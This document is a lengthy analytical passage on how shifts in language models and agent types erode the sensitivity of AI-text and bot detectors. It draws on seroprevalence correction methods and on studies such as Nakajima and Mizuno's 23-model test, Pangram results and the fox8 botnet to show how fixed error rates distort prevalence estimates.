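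Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022) corrected for this decline in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, which tested 97,950 blood samples from eight Brazilian cities. They warn that the raw share of positive tests increasingly underestimates the share of people who have had the virus as an epidemic goes on. They used a separate sensitivity for each week's infections instead of one fixed value. Each was the initial sensitivity multiplied by the probability that a person still tests positive after the weeks that have passed. They estimated that probability from repeat donors rather than from another group with known infection dates, because that group had been more seriously ill than most donors and its antibodies were a poor guide to theirs.

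The size of a false trend also depends on the test. *Accounting for assay performance when estimating the temporal dynamics in SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence*, an analysis of surveys in the United States, found that its model fit better when it allowed for declining detection. The results supported a fast decline for Abbott's test but showed no clear decline for Roche's. Two surveys of the same people could therefore have shown different trends if they used different tests. Two agent detectors could likewise show different trends on the same platform if new agents escape one more easily than the other.

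*How to detect and reduce potential sources of biases* points out that the share of people who have ever had an infection cannot fall in a closed population. If the measured share falls by more than sampling variation can explain, antibodies have therefore probably waned. Researchers who count agents cannot use this check, because the share of agents on a platform can really fall when operators shut agents down or platforms ban them. A measured decline does not by itself show that the detector has become worse.

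### Why the confidence interval does not reveal the error

The usual confidence interval reflects how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but not the error caused by outdated error rates. In the last period of the example, the true prevalence is 20% and the estimate is 5.9%. With 10,000 sampled accounts and error rates treated as known, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 6.6%. With a million accounts, it runs from 5.81% to 5.95%, so the larger sample makes the researcher more certain of a wrong estimate.

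The interval widens to between 2.5% and 9.3% if Edwards and colleagues' variance formula is used to include the uncertainty from an old validation sample of 200 agents and 200 humans. It still excludes the true value by a wide margin. A larger validation sample from the same old population would narrow the interval again, because it would measure the old error rates more precisely.

The false trend can look more certain than the individual estimates. When a researcher subtracts one period's estimate from another's, the old specificity cancels out, which removes most of the uncertainty due to the validation sample. In the example, the estimate falls by 4.1 percentage points between the first and last periods. If each period has its own random sample of 10,000 accounts, sampling error gives this difference a standard error of about 0.5 points. A significance test would therefore strongly support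 a decline, although prevalence rose by ten points.

Collecting more data did little to reduce this kind of error in simulations by Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (*Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, 2018). Their classifier mislabelled 20% of each of two groups in a network. Without correction, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 people hardly changed the accuracy of the estimates. The larger sample did improve accuracy when they corrected the estimates using the right error rates.

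### What happens to pairs of accounts

A study of interactions has to label both accounts in each pair. If the detector's errors on the two accounts are independent, the probability that it correctly labels a pair of agents is its sensitivity squared. When sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.30, that probability falls from 0.81 to 0.09.

In their 2018 paper, Berry and colleagues give the full set of probabilities for pairs. In the table below, Se and Sp are the current sensitivity and specificity.

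| True pair | Labelled agent-agent | Labelled agent-human | Labelled human-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-agent | Se² | 2 × Se × (1 − Se) | (1 − Se)² |
| Agent-human | Se × (1 − Sp) | Se × Sp + (1 − Se) × (1 − Sp) | (1 − Se) × Sp |
| Human-human | (1 − Sp)² | 2 × Sp × (1 − Sp) | Sp² |

With a specificity of 0.95, the two sensitivities from the running example give these values:

| True pair | Sensitivity | Labelled agent-agent | Labelled agent-human | Labelled human-human |
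|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-agent | 0.90 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Agent-agent | 0.30 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| Agent-human | 0.90 | 4.5% | 86% | 9.5% |
| Agent-human | 0.30 | 1.5% | 32% | 66.5% |
| Human-human | Either | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

At the lower sensitivity, the detector labels almost half of all agent-agent pairs as conversations between two humans.

A researcher can correct counts of pairs much as the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects counts of accounts, by solving the three equations that link true pairs to labelled pairs. The solution is right on average if the error rates are right and the errors are independent. Suppose the researcher still uses the old sensitivity of 0.90 after it has fallen to 0.30, and the data contain 20,000 interacting pairs. Agents make up 20% of the accounts in these pairs, counting an account once for every pair it belongs to. The agents favour one another,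 so half of their contacts are with other agents.

| Type of pair | True number | Number labelled | Estimate with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-agent | 2,000 | 275 | 173 |
| Agent-human | 4,000 | 3,450 | 2,007 |
| Human-human | 14,000 | 16,275 | 17,820 |

The estimate for agent-human pairs is half the true number, and the estimate for agent-agent pairs is less than a tenth of the true number. The estimates imply that only 15% of agents' contacts are with other agents, when the true figure is 50%. A study based on them would wrongly conclude that agents talk mostly to humans. The correction makes the count of agent-agent pairs less accurate here, because it removes false pairs at the old rate and then scales up the remainder by too little.

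Berry and colleagues found a similar loss of structure in their 2018 simulations when they left the labels uncorrected. They measured homophily, the tendency to connect within one's own group, on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (contact only within the group). True homophily in their networks averaged 0.42. With 20% of each group mislabelled, the estimates were too low by 0.35 on average, and a minority that made up 20% of the network appeared to make up about 30%. Correcting with the true error rates removed nearly all of the average error but made the estimates more variable. The researchers say the most important limitation of their work is that it assumes the error rate is known.

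### When detection depends on who talks to whom

The table of pair probabilities assumes that detection errors are independent and that the error rates are current. Errors are not independent if agents that are easy to detect mostly interact with one another. Suppose that half of the agents are of an old type, which the detector identifies 90% of the time, and half are of a new type, which it identifies 30% of the time. Average sensitivity is 0.60. If the agents mix at random, the detector identifies both agents in 36% of agent-agent pairs (0.60 squared). This rises to 45% if each type interacts only with its own kind, and falls to 27% if agents interact only with the other type. A researcher with a correct, up-to-date average sensitivity could therefore still misestimate the number of agent-agent pairs.

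One operator running a batch of accounts on the same model with the same instructions could easily produce such clusters of errors. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a classifier infers gender from first names and treats everyone called Leslie as a woman. If most Leslies in one community are men, the errors cluster there and distort estimates of how much men and women mix. An error on a well-connected account also matters more than one on an isolated account, because it recurs in every pair that includes the account.

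Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to this problem. In the 2020 paper, Berry and colleagues simulated networks of 4,000 people in which a person's group depended partly on the traits of that person's contacts. They compared three classifiers that scored nearly the same on a standard measure of ranking accuracy (0.846 to 0.853), but the average error in estimated homophily ranged from 0.8% to 17.6% of the true value. The worst classifier ignored information about the network and underestimated homophily. When the researchers changed how group membership arose, the same kind of classifier overestimated homophily, so the error cannot be assumed to always make groups look less clustered than they are.

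Agents that the detector misses may also behave differently from those it catches. Suppose there are 1,000 equally active agents of each type, and the old type sends 20% of its replies to humans while the new type sends 80%. The true average is 50%. If the detector catches 900 of the old type and 300 of the new, the caught agents send only 35% of their replies to humans. Multiplying the number of caught agents to allow for the missed ones would fix the count but not this percentage, because it treats the missed agents as if they behaved like the caught ones.

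False positives can offset other errors in the estimate. If the other 8,000 accounts belong to humans, a detector with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 400 of them. If those humans are as active as the agents and send 90% of their replies to other humans, the average for all flagged accounts is 49%. This is close to the true value only by accident, and removing the false positives would make the estimate worse.

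### How differential misclassification can reverse a result

Statisticians call errors differential when they depend on the outcome under study, even after allowing for the true label and the other variables. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 agent posts receive a reply, compared with 50% of 9,000 human posts. The detector catches 90% of the agent posts without a reply but only 30% of those that receive one, perhaps because formulaic posts are easier to detect and less likely to attract replies. It also wrongly flags 5% of human posts, whether or not they receive a reply. Only 41% of the flagged posts then have a reply, compared with 52% of the unflagged ones, so the study would wrongly conclude that agents attract fewer replies than humans.

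If the detector instead caught the same 54% of agent posts whether or not they had replies, flagged posts would have a reply rate of about 55% and unflagged ones about 51%. The difference would be smaller than the true difference but have the right sign. Many researchers expect misclassification to have only this effect.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows why that expectation is unsafe. The researchers compared human labels of toxicity with those of Perspective API on 448,000 comments from news sites. The classifier was 92% accurate, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used the classifier's labels in a regression, they found a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity. With the human labels, they detected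 none.

They also ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. When a classifier with 72% accuracy made errors unrelated to the outcome, ignoring those errors biased the estimated effect towards zero. A slightly more accurate classifier, at 74%, missed more positives and produced fewer false positives as the outcome increased. Ignoring its errors gave an estimated effect with the wrong sign.

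Correcting with overall error rates does not solve this. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested one such method, which needs only summary figures like those in a published validation study. It could not account for errors that depended on other variables, and it overstated the precision of its results because it treated the summary figures as exact. The method they recommend uses individually labelled items to model how errors vary with the study's other variables. It recovered the true effects in both kinds of simulation, although the researchers assumed that the human labels were correct and that they had specified the error model properly.

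For a simple comparison of prevalence between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to each group with that group's own error rates. If two communities both contain 10% agents but specificity is 0.95 in one and 0.90 in the other, correcting both with the first community's error rates gives estimates of 10% and 15.3%, while correcting each with its own rates gives 10% for both.

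TeBlunthuis and colleagues expect systematic errors when researchers apply a classifier outside its intended context, or when the classifier affects the behaviour under study, as moderation tools do. For example, a platform that bans the accounts its detector flags reduces how long the most easily detected agents stay active. A researcher who used the same detector to study how long agents stay active would then find that they disappear quickly, even if the agents it missed stayed active for longer.

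Few researchers have corrected for such errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported measures of classifier performance, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

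## How new language models change what text detectors catch

A new language model can lower a detector's sensitivity even if nobody has altered the detector or tried to evade it. Researchers have measured this on text, where they can have many models rewrite the same human-written passages and count how many rewrites a detector flags. These tests don't directly measure how well detectors catch whole accounts, but they do provide measured sensitivities, whereas the earlier examples used invented ones.

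### What a supervised detector learns

Most text detectors are supervised classifiers, which developers train on texts labelled as human or AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two ways to build one. Developers can train a classifier on features they choose, such as stylistic habits or perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the wording). Or they can train a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa further on the labelled texts, so that it learns its own features. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) explains that developers usually produce the AI examples by having a language model rewrite human texts from before 2022.

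In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained a simple detector by recording how often each word occurs in AI-written sentences and in human-written ones. If "findings" occurs in 4% of the AI sentences and 1% of the human sentences, each appearance of the word counts as evidence for AI, because it is four times as likely in an AI sentence. The detector adds up the evidence from all words, present or absent, and averages it over the sentences of a text.

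The models in the detector's training data use "findings" in 4% of their sentences, while people use it in 1%. If a new model also uses it in 1%, the word no longer helps distinguish that model's texts from human ones, but the detector still treats it as a sign of AI. The new model may have other habits that would identify its texts, but the detector wasn't trained to recognize them.

More generally, Ren and colleagues state that many different rules can perfectly separate the human texts from the AI texts in a training set. These rules may disagree about kinds of text missing from that set, and perfect training accuracy does not show which rule is right about them. If a new model writes such text, a detector that made no errors in training can label it human.

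A detector may flag a smaller share of AI texts when they come from a new model, which lowers its sensitivity. Its specificity doesn't change as long as people write as before and the threshold stays the same, because it still flags the same share of human texts.

### Detection of 23 model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno started with 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, and split equally among the health, life, physical and social sciences. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite every abstract. Fourteen were from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. Each model condensed the abstract into bullet points, then expanded those into a new abstract. The researchers converted curved quotation marks, long dashes and similar typography to plain characters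 in all texts so that their detectors could not identify the source from these characters alone.

They trained RoBERTa-based detectors on 3,164 of the papers, tested them on 791 others, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human-written abstracts. This kept specificity at about 99%, so only sensitivity could vary.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its text across the 23 versions. The median was 99.3% when the training data also included the vendor's earlier versions. Just after a release, however, text from the new model reaches readers before anyone has collected training examples. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this situation by training detectors only on the vendor's past versions. They could do this for only 20 of the 23 versions, because each vendor's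 earliest version has no predecessor in the study.

For 18 of those 20 versions, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. Detection could remain high even after a large change in a model's design. Unlike its predecessors, Meta's Llama 4 sends each piece of text through only part of its network, yet detectors trained on those predecessors caught 99.2% of its rewrites. For the other two versions, detectors trained on past versions caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family whose weights the company published.

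Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the test with other thresholds, the word-frequency detector, and other rewriting instructions. The table shows the share of rewrites caught by detectors trained only on past versions.

| Variation | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1% false positives | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Threshold at 5% false positives | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Threshold at 0.5% false positives | 19.0% | 2.2% |
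| Word-frequency detector | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Same instructions, 500 abstracts | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| "Academic language" instructions, 500 abstracts | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| "Clarity and coherence" instructions, 500 abstracts | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The runs with 500 abstracts had far less training data, which weakened every detector. But in those runs, detectors trained on the tested version still caught at least 93% of GPT-5's rewrites and at least 75% of Muse-Glimmer's, so the smaller sample cannot explain most of the drop. Allowing five times as many false positives recovered only part of the loss.

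Hao expects detectors with explicit features to transfer better to unseen models than fine-tuned ones, because broad stylistic tendencies are less tied to one training set. The word-frequency detector uses explicit features, but it caught even fewer of the rewrites in this test. Other kinds of explicit features may transfer better.

Detectors built without any PNAS abstracts did even worse. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four public detectors. Two were classifiers trained on the output of older models, and the other two need no training and score a text by how predictable it is to other language models. At 1% false positives, the highest detection rate for any model version was 30.3%. The main experiment was therefore a favourable setting, because its detectors were trained and tested on abstracts from the same journal, with the same rewriting instructions.

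### Detectors that nobody updates, and detectors that forget

Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each vendor's earliest version in the study and never updated it. The results differed greatly between vendors. The detector trained on GPT-4, from June 2023, caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. The detector trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. Detection also did not decline steadily from one version to the next.

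The researchers also trained one detector for each of the 23 versions and tested it on all of them. Detection depended more on a model's generation than on the company that made it. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out the same month. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, which the same company released almost three years later.

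Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. The detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions, GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The study includes 104 pairs of versions that the same vendor released on different dates. In 47 of these pairs, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites, and in 41, the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's.

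Replacing an old detector with one trained on the latest models can distort a count of AI text that covers texts from several years. The new detector can have higher sensitivity for this year's texts but lower sensitivity for those from 2023. If a researcher then corrects the whole series using the sensitivity for this year's texts, they will underestimate how common AI text was in the early years and overestimate its growth.

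### Vocabulary distance

If two models favour the same words, a detector trained on one has a better chance of recognising the other. To test this, Nakajima and Mizuno pooled all the rewrites by each version and calculated what share of the total each word made up. They then compared these distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it is

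JSD(P, Q) = ½ × D(P‖M) + ½ × D(Q‖M), where M = ½ × (P + Q).

M is the average of the two distributions. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far each one lies from that average:

D(P‖M) = sum over all words w of P(w) × log₂[P(w) / M(w)].

The result is 0 if two models have identical word frequencies and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, suppose two models use only the words "show" and "demonstrate". One uses each word half the time, while the other uses "show" 90% of the time. Their average is 70% "show" and 30% "demonstrate". The first model's divergence from this average is 0.126 and the second's is 0.168, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.147.

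The 23 versions form 253 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the divergence between the two vocabularies with the share of rewrites caught by a detector trained on one version and tested on the other, averaged over both directions. The rank correlation was −0.85, so detection tended strongly to be lower for pairs with more distant vocabularies. The pairs are not independent, because each version belongs to 22 of them. The researchers therefore shuffled the version labels 10,000 times to test whether chance could explain the correlation, and no shuffle produced one as strong.

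The correlation with distance in vocabulary was still −0.80 after the researchers adjusted for the gap between release dates, differences in length and whether the vendors differed, so this distance is not just a stand-in for time. The correlation was stronger within vendors (−0.92) than between them (−0.74). Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5 had the vocabularies farthest from those of their vendors' nearest earlier versions, and detectors trained on past versions missed these two most.

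Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with another measure. They represented the content and style of sentences as numbers, and counted how often a simple classifier using those numbers confused two models. Detectors transferred better between models that were easier to confuse, with a correlation of 0.755 for five models from different families. Ren and colleagues call the analysis suggestive because there were exceptions. For example, GPT-5.5's sentences overlapped with those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 in a two-dimensional plot, yet detectors trained on GPT-5.5 did poorly on other models.

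Neither analysis shows that vocabulary causes detection to fail. A model with new word habits may also have new sentence structures, and RoBERTa could be responding to those. The rank correlation supports using vocabulary distance as a sign that a detector needs re-validation, but it can't convert that distance into a sensitivity value for the Rogan-Gladen formula.

### What a new model does to the corrected share

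Suppose a researcher validated a detector on older models and found that its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99. AI wrote 20% of the abstracts in a new collection, all of them with a single model that is new to the detector. The next table combines these assumptions with the shares that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for detectors trained on past versions.

| Model behind the AI text | Share caught | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
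|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 99.2% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 | 94.7% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.5% | 17.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

When Muse-Glimmer writes a fifth of the abstracts, the detector flags 3.8% of those and 1% of the human-written ones, which makes 1.56% of the collection. The correction turns this into an estimated AI share of 0.6%, when the true share is 20%. With 10,000 abstracts, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.3% to 0.8%. If Muse-Glimmer had written every abstract, the estimate would still be only 2.9%.

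For the first three models, a fixed correction leaves an error of less than three percentage points, which many studies could tolerate. Errors this small are typical in the data, since 18 of the 20 new versions stayed above 85%. A researcher could therefore use a fixed correction through several releases without noticing a problem, and then see the estimate fall almost to zero at the next one.

The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, a lower rate than the 1% of human abstracts it flagged by mistake. If GPT-5.4 had written 20% of the collection, the corrected estimate would be −0.2%. That negative figure would at least be a warning. Muse-Glimmer's estimate of 0.6% would not be, because a collection with hardly any AI text would produce the same estimate.

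### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Detectors that academics train for a single study may be weaker than a professional product, so Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, the commercial detector that Elazar and Antoniak applied to computer science papers. Institutions also use Pangram to decide individual cases. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its 2026 tracks with it and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

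The researchers sent Pangram 5,000 human-written abstracts and 400 rewrites from each model version. Pangram labels a text as fully human-written, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, and the researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human-written. Pangram flagged one of the human-written abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound is 0.11%.

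Pangram's sensitivity varied far more. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, with the other versions in between. If a collection is again 20% AI-written, a researcher who corrects with a sensitivity of 0.99 and, this time, Pangram's own specificity would estimate 18.9% if GPT-5 wrote the AI text and 4.1% if Muse-Glimmer did.

GPT-5 was thus the easiest version for Pangram to detect, although it was one of the two on which detectors trained on past versions collapsed. Training data would explain the difference. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the tested version of Pangram in May 2026, so Pangram's developers had nine months to collect examples of GPT-5's text. Muse-Glimmer came out three months after that version of Pangram. However, Nakajima and Mizuno had no access to Pangram's training data, so this explanation is an inference.

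Timing aside, Muse-Glimmer may also be harder to detect because it changes less of the text and so may leave fewer traces. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its rewrites stayed closer to the originals than those of almost any other version, and they kept the largest share of the original numbers. GPT-5's rewrites strayed farthest. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites do contain traces that a detector can learn. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97.4% of its rewrites, but detectors trained on all 23 versions together still missed about a third.

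Pangram's miss rate also differed by discipline. The rate was highest for health abstracts, at 45.2%, and lowest for social science abstracts, at 26.5%. Physical science (31.4%) and life science (33.4%) fell in between. The health sciences figure is the least certain of the four because it rests on only 40 papers, each rewritten 23 times. If the gap is real, correcting every field with a single sensitivity distorts comparisons between them. For example, if AI wrote 20% of the abstracts in every field, with the same mix of models, correcting with Pangram's overall sensitivity of about 68% would give estimates of about 16% for the health sciences and 22% for the social sciences.

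### GPT-5.4 at its release

Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram once, in September 2026. Ren and colleagues tested it before and after an update, which shows more directly how detection changes as developers update their training data for new models. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 arXiv abstracts written in 2010. Pangram 3.2, then the current version, labelled 34% of the rewrites as AI-generated or AI-assisted and the rest as fully human. It made no mistakes on the 100 originals and was nearly perfect on rewrites of the same abstracts by older models. After the company released Pangram 3.3.2 in May, detection of GPT-5.4's rewrites rose significantly. Ren and colleagues presume that the developers had added examples from the new model to the training data.

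According to Ren and colleagues, the company reported in March that Pangram's sensitivity to GPT-5.4 was 99.5%. Chance cannot explain the gap, since 34 detections in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 25% to 44%. Ren and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest that their texts may have differed in length from the company's, and that their rewriting instructions and scientific abstracts may have been unlike anything in Pangram's training data.

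Short texts and unusual instructions can't fully explain the misses without the new model, because Pangram caught nearly all of the older models' rewrites of the same abstracts. A combination is more plausible. GPT-5.4 may have been recognisable in the kinds of text that the company tested but not in rewritten abstracts. Both figures could then be correct for their own populations, an example of the transportability problem. A researcher who used the company's 99.5% to correct a count of abstracts in March 2026 would have estimated a true share of 20% as 6.8%.

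The two months until the update can distort comparisons between periods. If a researcher had always used the latest version of Pangram from February to June 2026, the measured share of AI text could have fallen in March, as people adopted GPT-5.4, and jumped in May, even if the true share never changed.

### Whether newer models are always harder to detect

A model's release date by itself predicts little about how hard its text is to detect, so researchers can't rely on it to anticipate the direction of a detector's error. Hao writes that detectors developed for earlier generations often struggle with the fluency and stylistic diversity of newer systems, and that describes many of the failures above. But across the 23 versions, Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relationship between release date and the share of text that Pangram missed (a rank correlation of 0.25, with a p-value of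 0.25). With so few versions, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but GPT-5 rules out a strict increase with each release, because it was one of the later versions and Pangram missed the smallest share of its text.

Another dataset, *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite trend. It contains English and Russian texts from 38 language models. Some of the texts mix human and AI writing, and the researchers trained detectors to find the AI-written passages. They scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI-written passages found with the share of reported passages that are right. For one of their two detectors, F1 was 0.11 higher for each year newer the language model was.

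Tolstykh and colleagues call this trend an artifact. The oldest models in their test set are also the smallest open ones, which the training data covers poorly. F1 was between 0.29 and 0.50 for these models and between 0.83 and 0.90 for leading commercial ones. On older datasets, their detectors did better on GPT-3.5, which was in their training data, than on the older GPT-2 and CTRL, which were not. Although these results are for locating passages rather than labelling whole texts, they fit the failure of the GPT-5.6 detectors on GPT-4. An old model can be as hard to recognise as a new one if the training data does not represent it.

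In a further experiment, Tolstykh and colleagues removed one company's entire family of models from a whole-text detector's training data, then tested the detector on a model from that family. Sensitivity at 1% false positives changed little, from 94.1% to 94.7% for a DeepSeek model, from 85.9% to 84.6% for a Mistral model and from 93.4% to 93.2% for a Llama model. The researchers conclude that diverse training data teaches a detector general signs of AI writing rather than the quirks of one family.

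Diverse training data seems to help less against a new generation of models. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on all 11 versions that preceded GPT-5, from all three vendors, it caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, no more than a detector trained on OpenAI's versions alone. They also found that detection often carries over between contemporary models from different vendors, and the families that Tolstykh and colleagues removed still had contemporaries in the training data. Leaving out a family is therefore a weak test of whether a detector will recognise next year's models, and leaving out every model released after a certain date is a better one.

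### Steps rather than gradual decay

An earlier benchmark, *EvoBench* (2025), tested detectors on successive versions of the same model families. Nakajima and Mizuno report that it trained supervised detectors once, on each family's earliest version, and that detectors lost accuracy on later ones. In their own study, sensitivity held up through most releases and collapsed at a few, rather than declining with each one. Training once on the earliest version can therefore work until one of these collapses occurs.

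Elapsed time is a poor guide to when a detector will lose its sensitivity. The detector trained on Qwen2.5 kept most of its sensitivity for almost two years. Detectors trained on OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, lost most of theirs when GPT-5 came out four months later. A researcher therefore can't model the loss the way Prete and colleagues modelled fading antibodies, with a curve that depends on the time since infection. Antibodies decline in a similar way in many people, so past declines help predict later ones. Nakajima and Mizuno observed only two collapses in sensitivity, which is too few to estimate how often they occur, and no one could have predicted them from the release dates.

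A detector's overall sensitivity can fall gradually even when it misses nearly everything from the new model, because people change models at different times. In the earlier example, if AI still writes 20% of the texts but Muse-Glimmer's share of those AI-written texts rises from zero to a quarter and then to a half, the corrected estimate falls from 20% to about 15% and then to about 10%.

The change can also be sudden. OpenAI offers some models under names that always point to the latest version. If the operator of many automated accounts uses such a name, the accounts can all move to a new model on the same day without any action by the operator.

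## How new kinds of agents escape detectors built for earlier bots

A new kind of agent works differently from earlier bots and so leaves different traces. For example, an account may hold conversations, whereas older bots only reposted links. A program may click through a site in an ordinary browser, whereas older ones requested pages directly. A coding tool may record its changes under its user's name. A new language model, by contrast, changes the words an agent writes, but the agent may still post, browse or commit code in the same way as before.

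A detector can fail on such an agent because the trace it looks for is missing or now resembles a human's. In the extreme case, it flags the new agents as often as it flags humans, and a fixed correction removes them from the count. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents in the running example are new agents of this kind. The detector flags 450 of the 500 old agents, 25 of the 500 new ones and 450 of the 9,000 humans, or 9.25% of all accounts. From this, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates a prevalence of 5%, which is the share of the old agents alone.

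### Social accounts run by a language model

Developers usually train account detectors on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. The detectors use features such as profile details, posting activity, follower networks and the text of posts. Traditional bots mostly followed fixed instructions to spam, follow other accounts or amplify a message. They could rarely keep up a conversation, but bots that use language models can.

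*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT and promoted cryptocurrency websites. The network is called fox8, after one of those sites. On average, 26% of an account's tweets were original, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies taken from other websites.

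Botometer, trained on data from before ChatGPT, gave the fox8 accounts bot scores near zero, the human end of its scale. Classifiers that look for machine-written text also failed to separate them from human accounts. The accounts stood out only when researchers compared them with one another. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts usually vary widely. A pair of fox8 accounts was also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair from a comparison group of accounts that had posted about AI. A detector of coordinated behaviour could find fox8, but it would miss an agent that acts alone.

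Yang and Menczer found the botnet because its accounts accidentally posted ChatGPT's standard message for refusing a request, which contained the phrase "as an AI language model". A search for the phrase over almost seven months returned 9,112 accounts. Of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others linked to the same three websites, so the researchers selected every account in the search results that linked to any of these sites.

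The researchers used a refusal phrase to choose the accounts in fox8, so every account in the sample had posted at least one refusal. A detector that searches for that phrase would therefore have a sensitivity of 100% on this sample. The sample also leaves out operators who filter out such messages, so a sensitivity measured on fox8 applies to careless operators. If their carelessness also makes their accounts easier to detect in other ways, that figure will be too high for careful operators.

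The sample also covers only some of the careless operators. If the 100 checked accounts were representative, about 2,200 of the 9,112 were bots, nearly twice as many as fox8 contains. Because the fox8 accounts seem to come from one source, they resemble each other more than 1,140 independently run agents would. A confidence interval for sensitivity that treats them as independent is therefore too narrow.

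For comparison, the researchers used 1,140 human accounts from four older datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT. This keeps machine-written text out of the human sample, but specificity measured on that sample applies to people from an earlier period.

Botometer's result on Fox8 covers one botnet on one platform in early 2023, so it can't be used to estimate a detector's sensitivity to the agents of 2026. The 2026 search for coordinated accounts on a platform for agents can't be used for this either, because the researchers could not measure what it missed.

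### Agents in ordinary browsers

Website operators could recognise many older bots by their network address, the name of their software or the absence of mouse and keyboard activity. AI browsing agents work in ordinary browsers, and some run on the user's own computer, so their address and browser name can match those of a human visitor.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors with only two labels, "human" and "bot". The human data came from recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, and the bot data were synthetic. They then gave the detectors 1,025 sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out web tasks in Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation tool.

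| Detector | Agent sessions labelled human | Agent sessions labelled bot |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| SAINT (a transformer for tabular data) | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| XGBoost (a set of decision trees) | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the misses to the lack of an "agent" label, which forces a detector to put every agent in the wrong class. That can't be the whole explanation, because XGBoost had the same two labels and missed no agents. The researchers call its success brittle because it relied on incidental features of these sessions, such as missing scroll events. The table matters for counting because it shows that detectors trained on the same earlier bots can differ by 39 percentage points in sensitivity to a new kind of agent.

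Even XGBoost could not count AI agents separately, because it put them in the same class as scripted bots. If 5% of a site's visits came from AI agents and another 5% from scripted bots, a perfect two-label detector would report 10%, which is correct for all automated traffic but twice the share of AI agents.

When the researchers added a third label for agents and trained on agent sessions, three types of detector each identified every agent in the test sets across ten runs. A test set contained about 154 agent sessions, so the 95% confidence interval for a single perfect run is 97.6% to 100%. The researchers also report a far narrower interval based on 22,990 predictions without a miss, but these came from only 2,299 sessions, each scored ten times, so they provide much less evidence than 22,990 independent predictions would.

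### What near-perfect laboratory scores depend on

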